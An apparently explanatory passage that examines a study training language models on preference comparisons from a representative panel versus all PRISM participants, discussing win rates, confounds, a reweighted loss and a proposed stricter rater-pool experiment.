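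The panel's model beat the model trained on everybody 61.8% of the time. But the two models differed in more than their participants' demographics. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so choosing different people also meant choosing different conversations. Sana and colleagues also gave both models the same number of training steps, so the panel's model was trained on each comparison about 20 times and the other only twice. When they shortened the panel's training to correct for this, the models ranked in the same order and the gaps shrank slightly.

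Sana and colleagues also trained a model on PRISM's own sample of 230 people chosen to represent the United States. The panel's model beat it 57.6% of the time. Both groups were meant to resemble the American population, though only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, so much of the panel's advantage may come from something other than representativeness. None of the five models in the main comparison was trained on 145 people picked at random, which would have been a useful check.

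Sana and colleagues also trained a model that kept everybody's comparisons and changed only how much each person counted. It minimised

( π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … ) / ( π₁ + π₂ + … )

where L₁ is the first person's average loss over all of his or her comparisons, and π₁ is that person's chance of being picked by the lottery. People from groups that were scarce in PRISM had a higher chance and so counted for more.

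This is a cleaner test, because both models learned from the same conversations, and the effect was much smaller. The reweighted model won 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). Even this small advantage may not be wholly due to demographics, because the reweighting also reduced the influence of people who made many comparisons. In the ordinary version, people who made more comparisons counted for more. The reweighting formula uses each person's *average* loss, so two people with the same chance of selection have equal influence, even if one made 100 comparisons and the other made 10.

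A stricter experiment would show two pools of raters the same pairs of answers. Recruiting them should not be difficult. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a project that recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to evaluate 28 models, paying £9 an hour. The project sorted people by age, ethnicity and politics, with separate groups for supporters of five British parties. At that rate and one minute per comparison, 50,000 comparisons from each of two pools would cost about £15,000 in pay. Researchers could then split each pool at random and train a model on each half to measure how much two models differ when their raters come from the same group.
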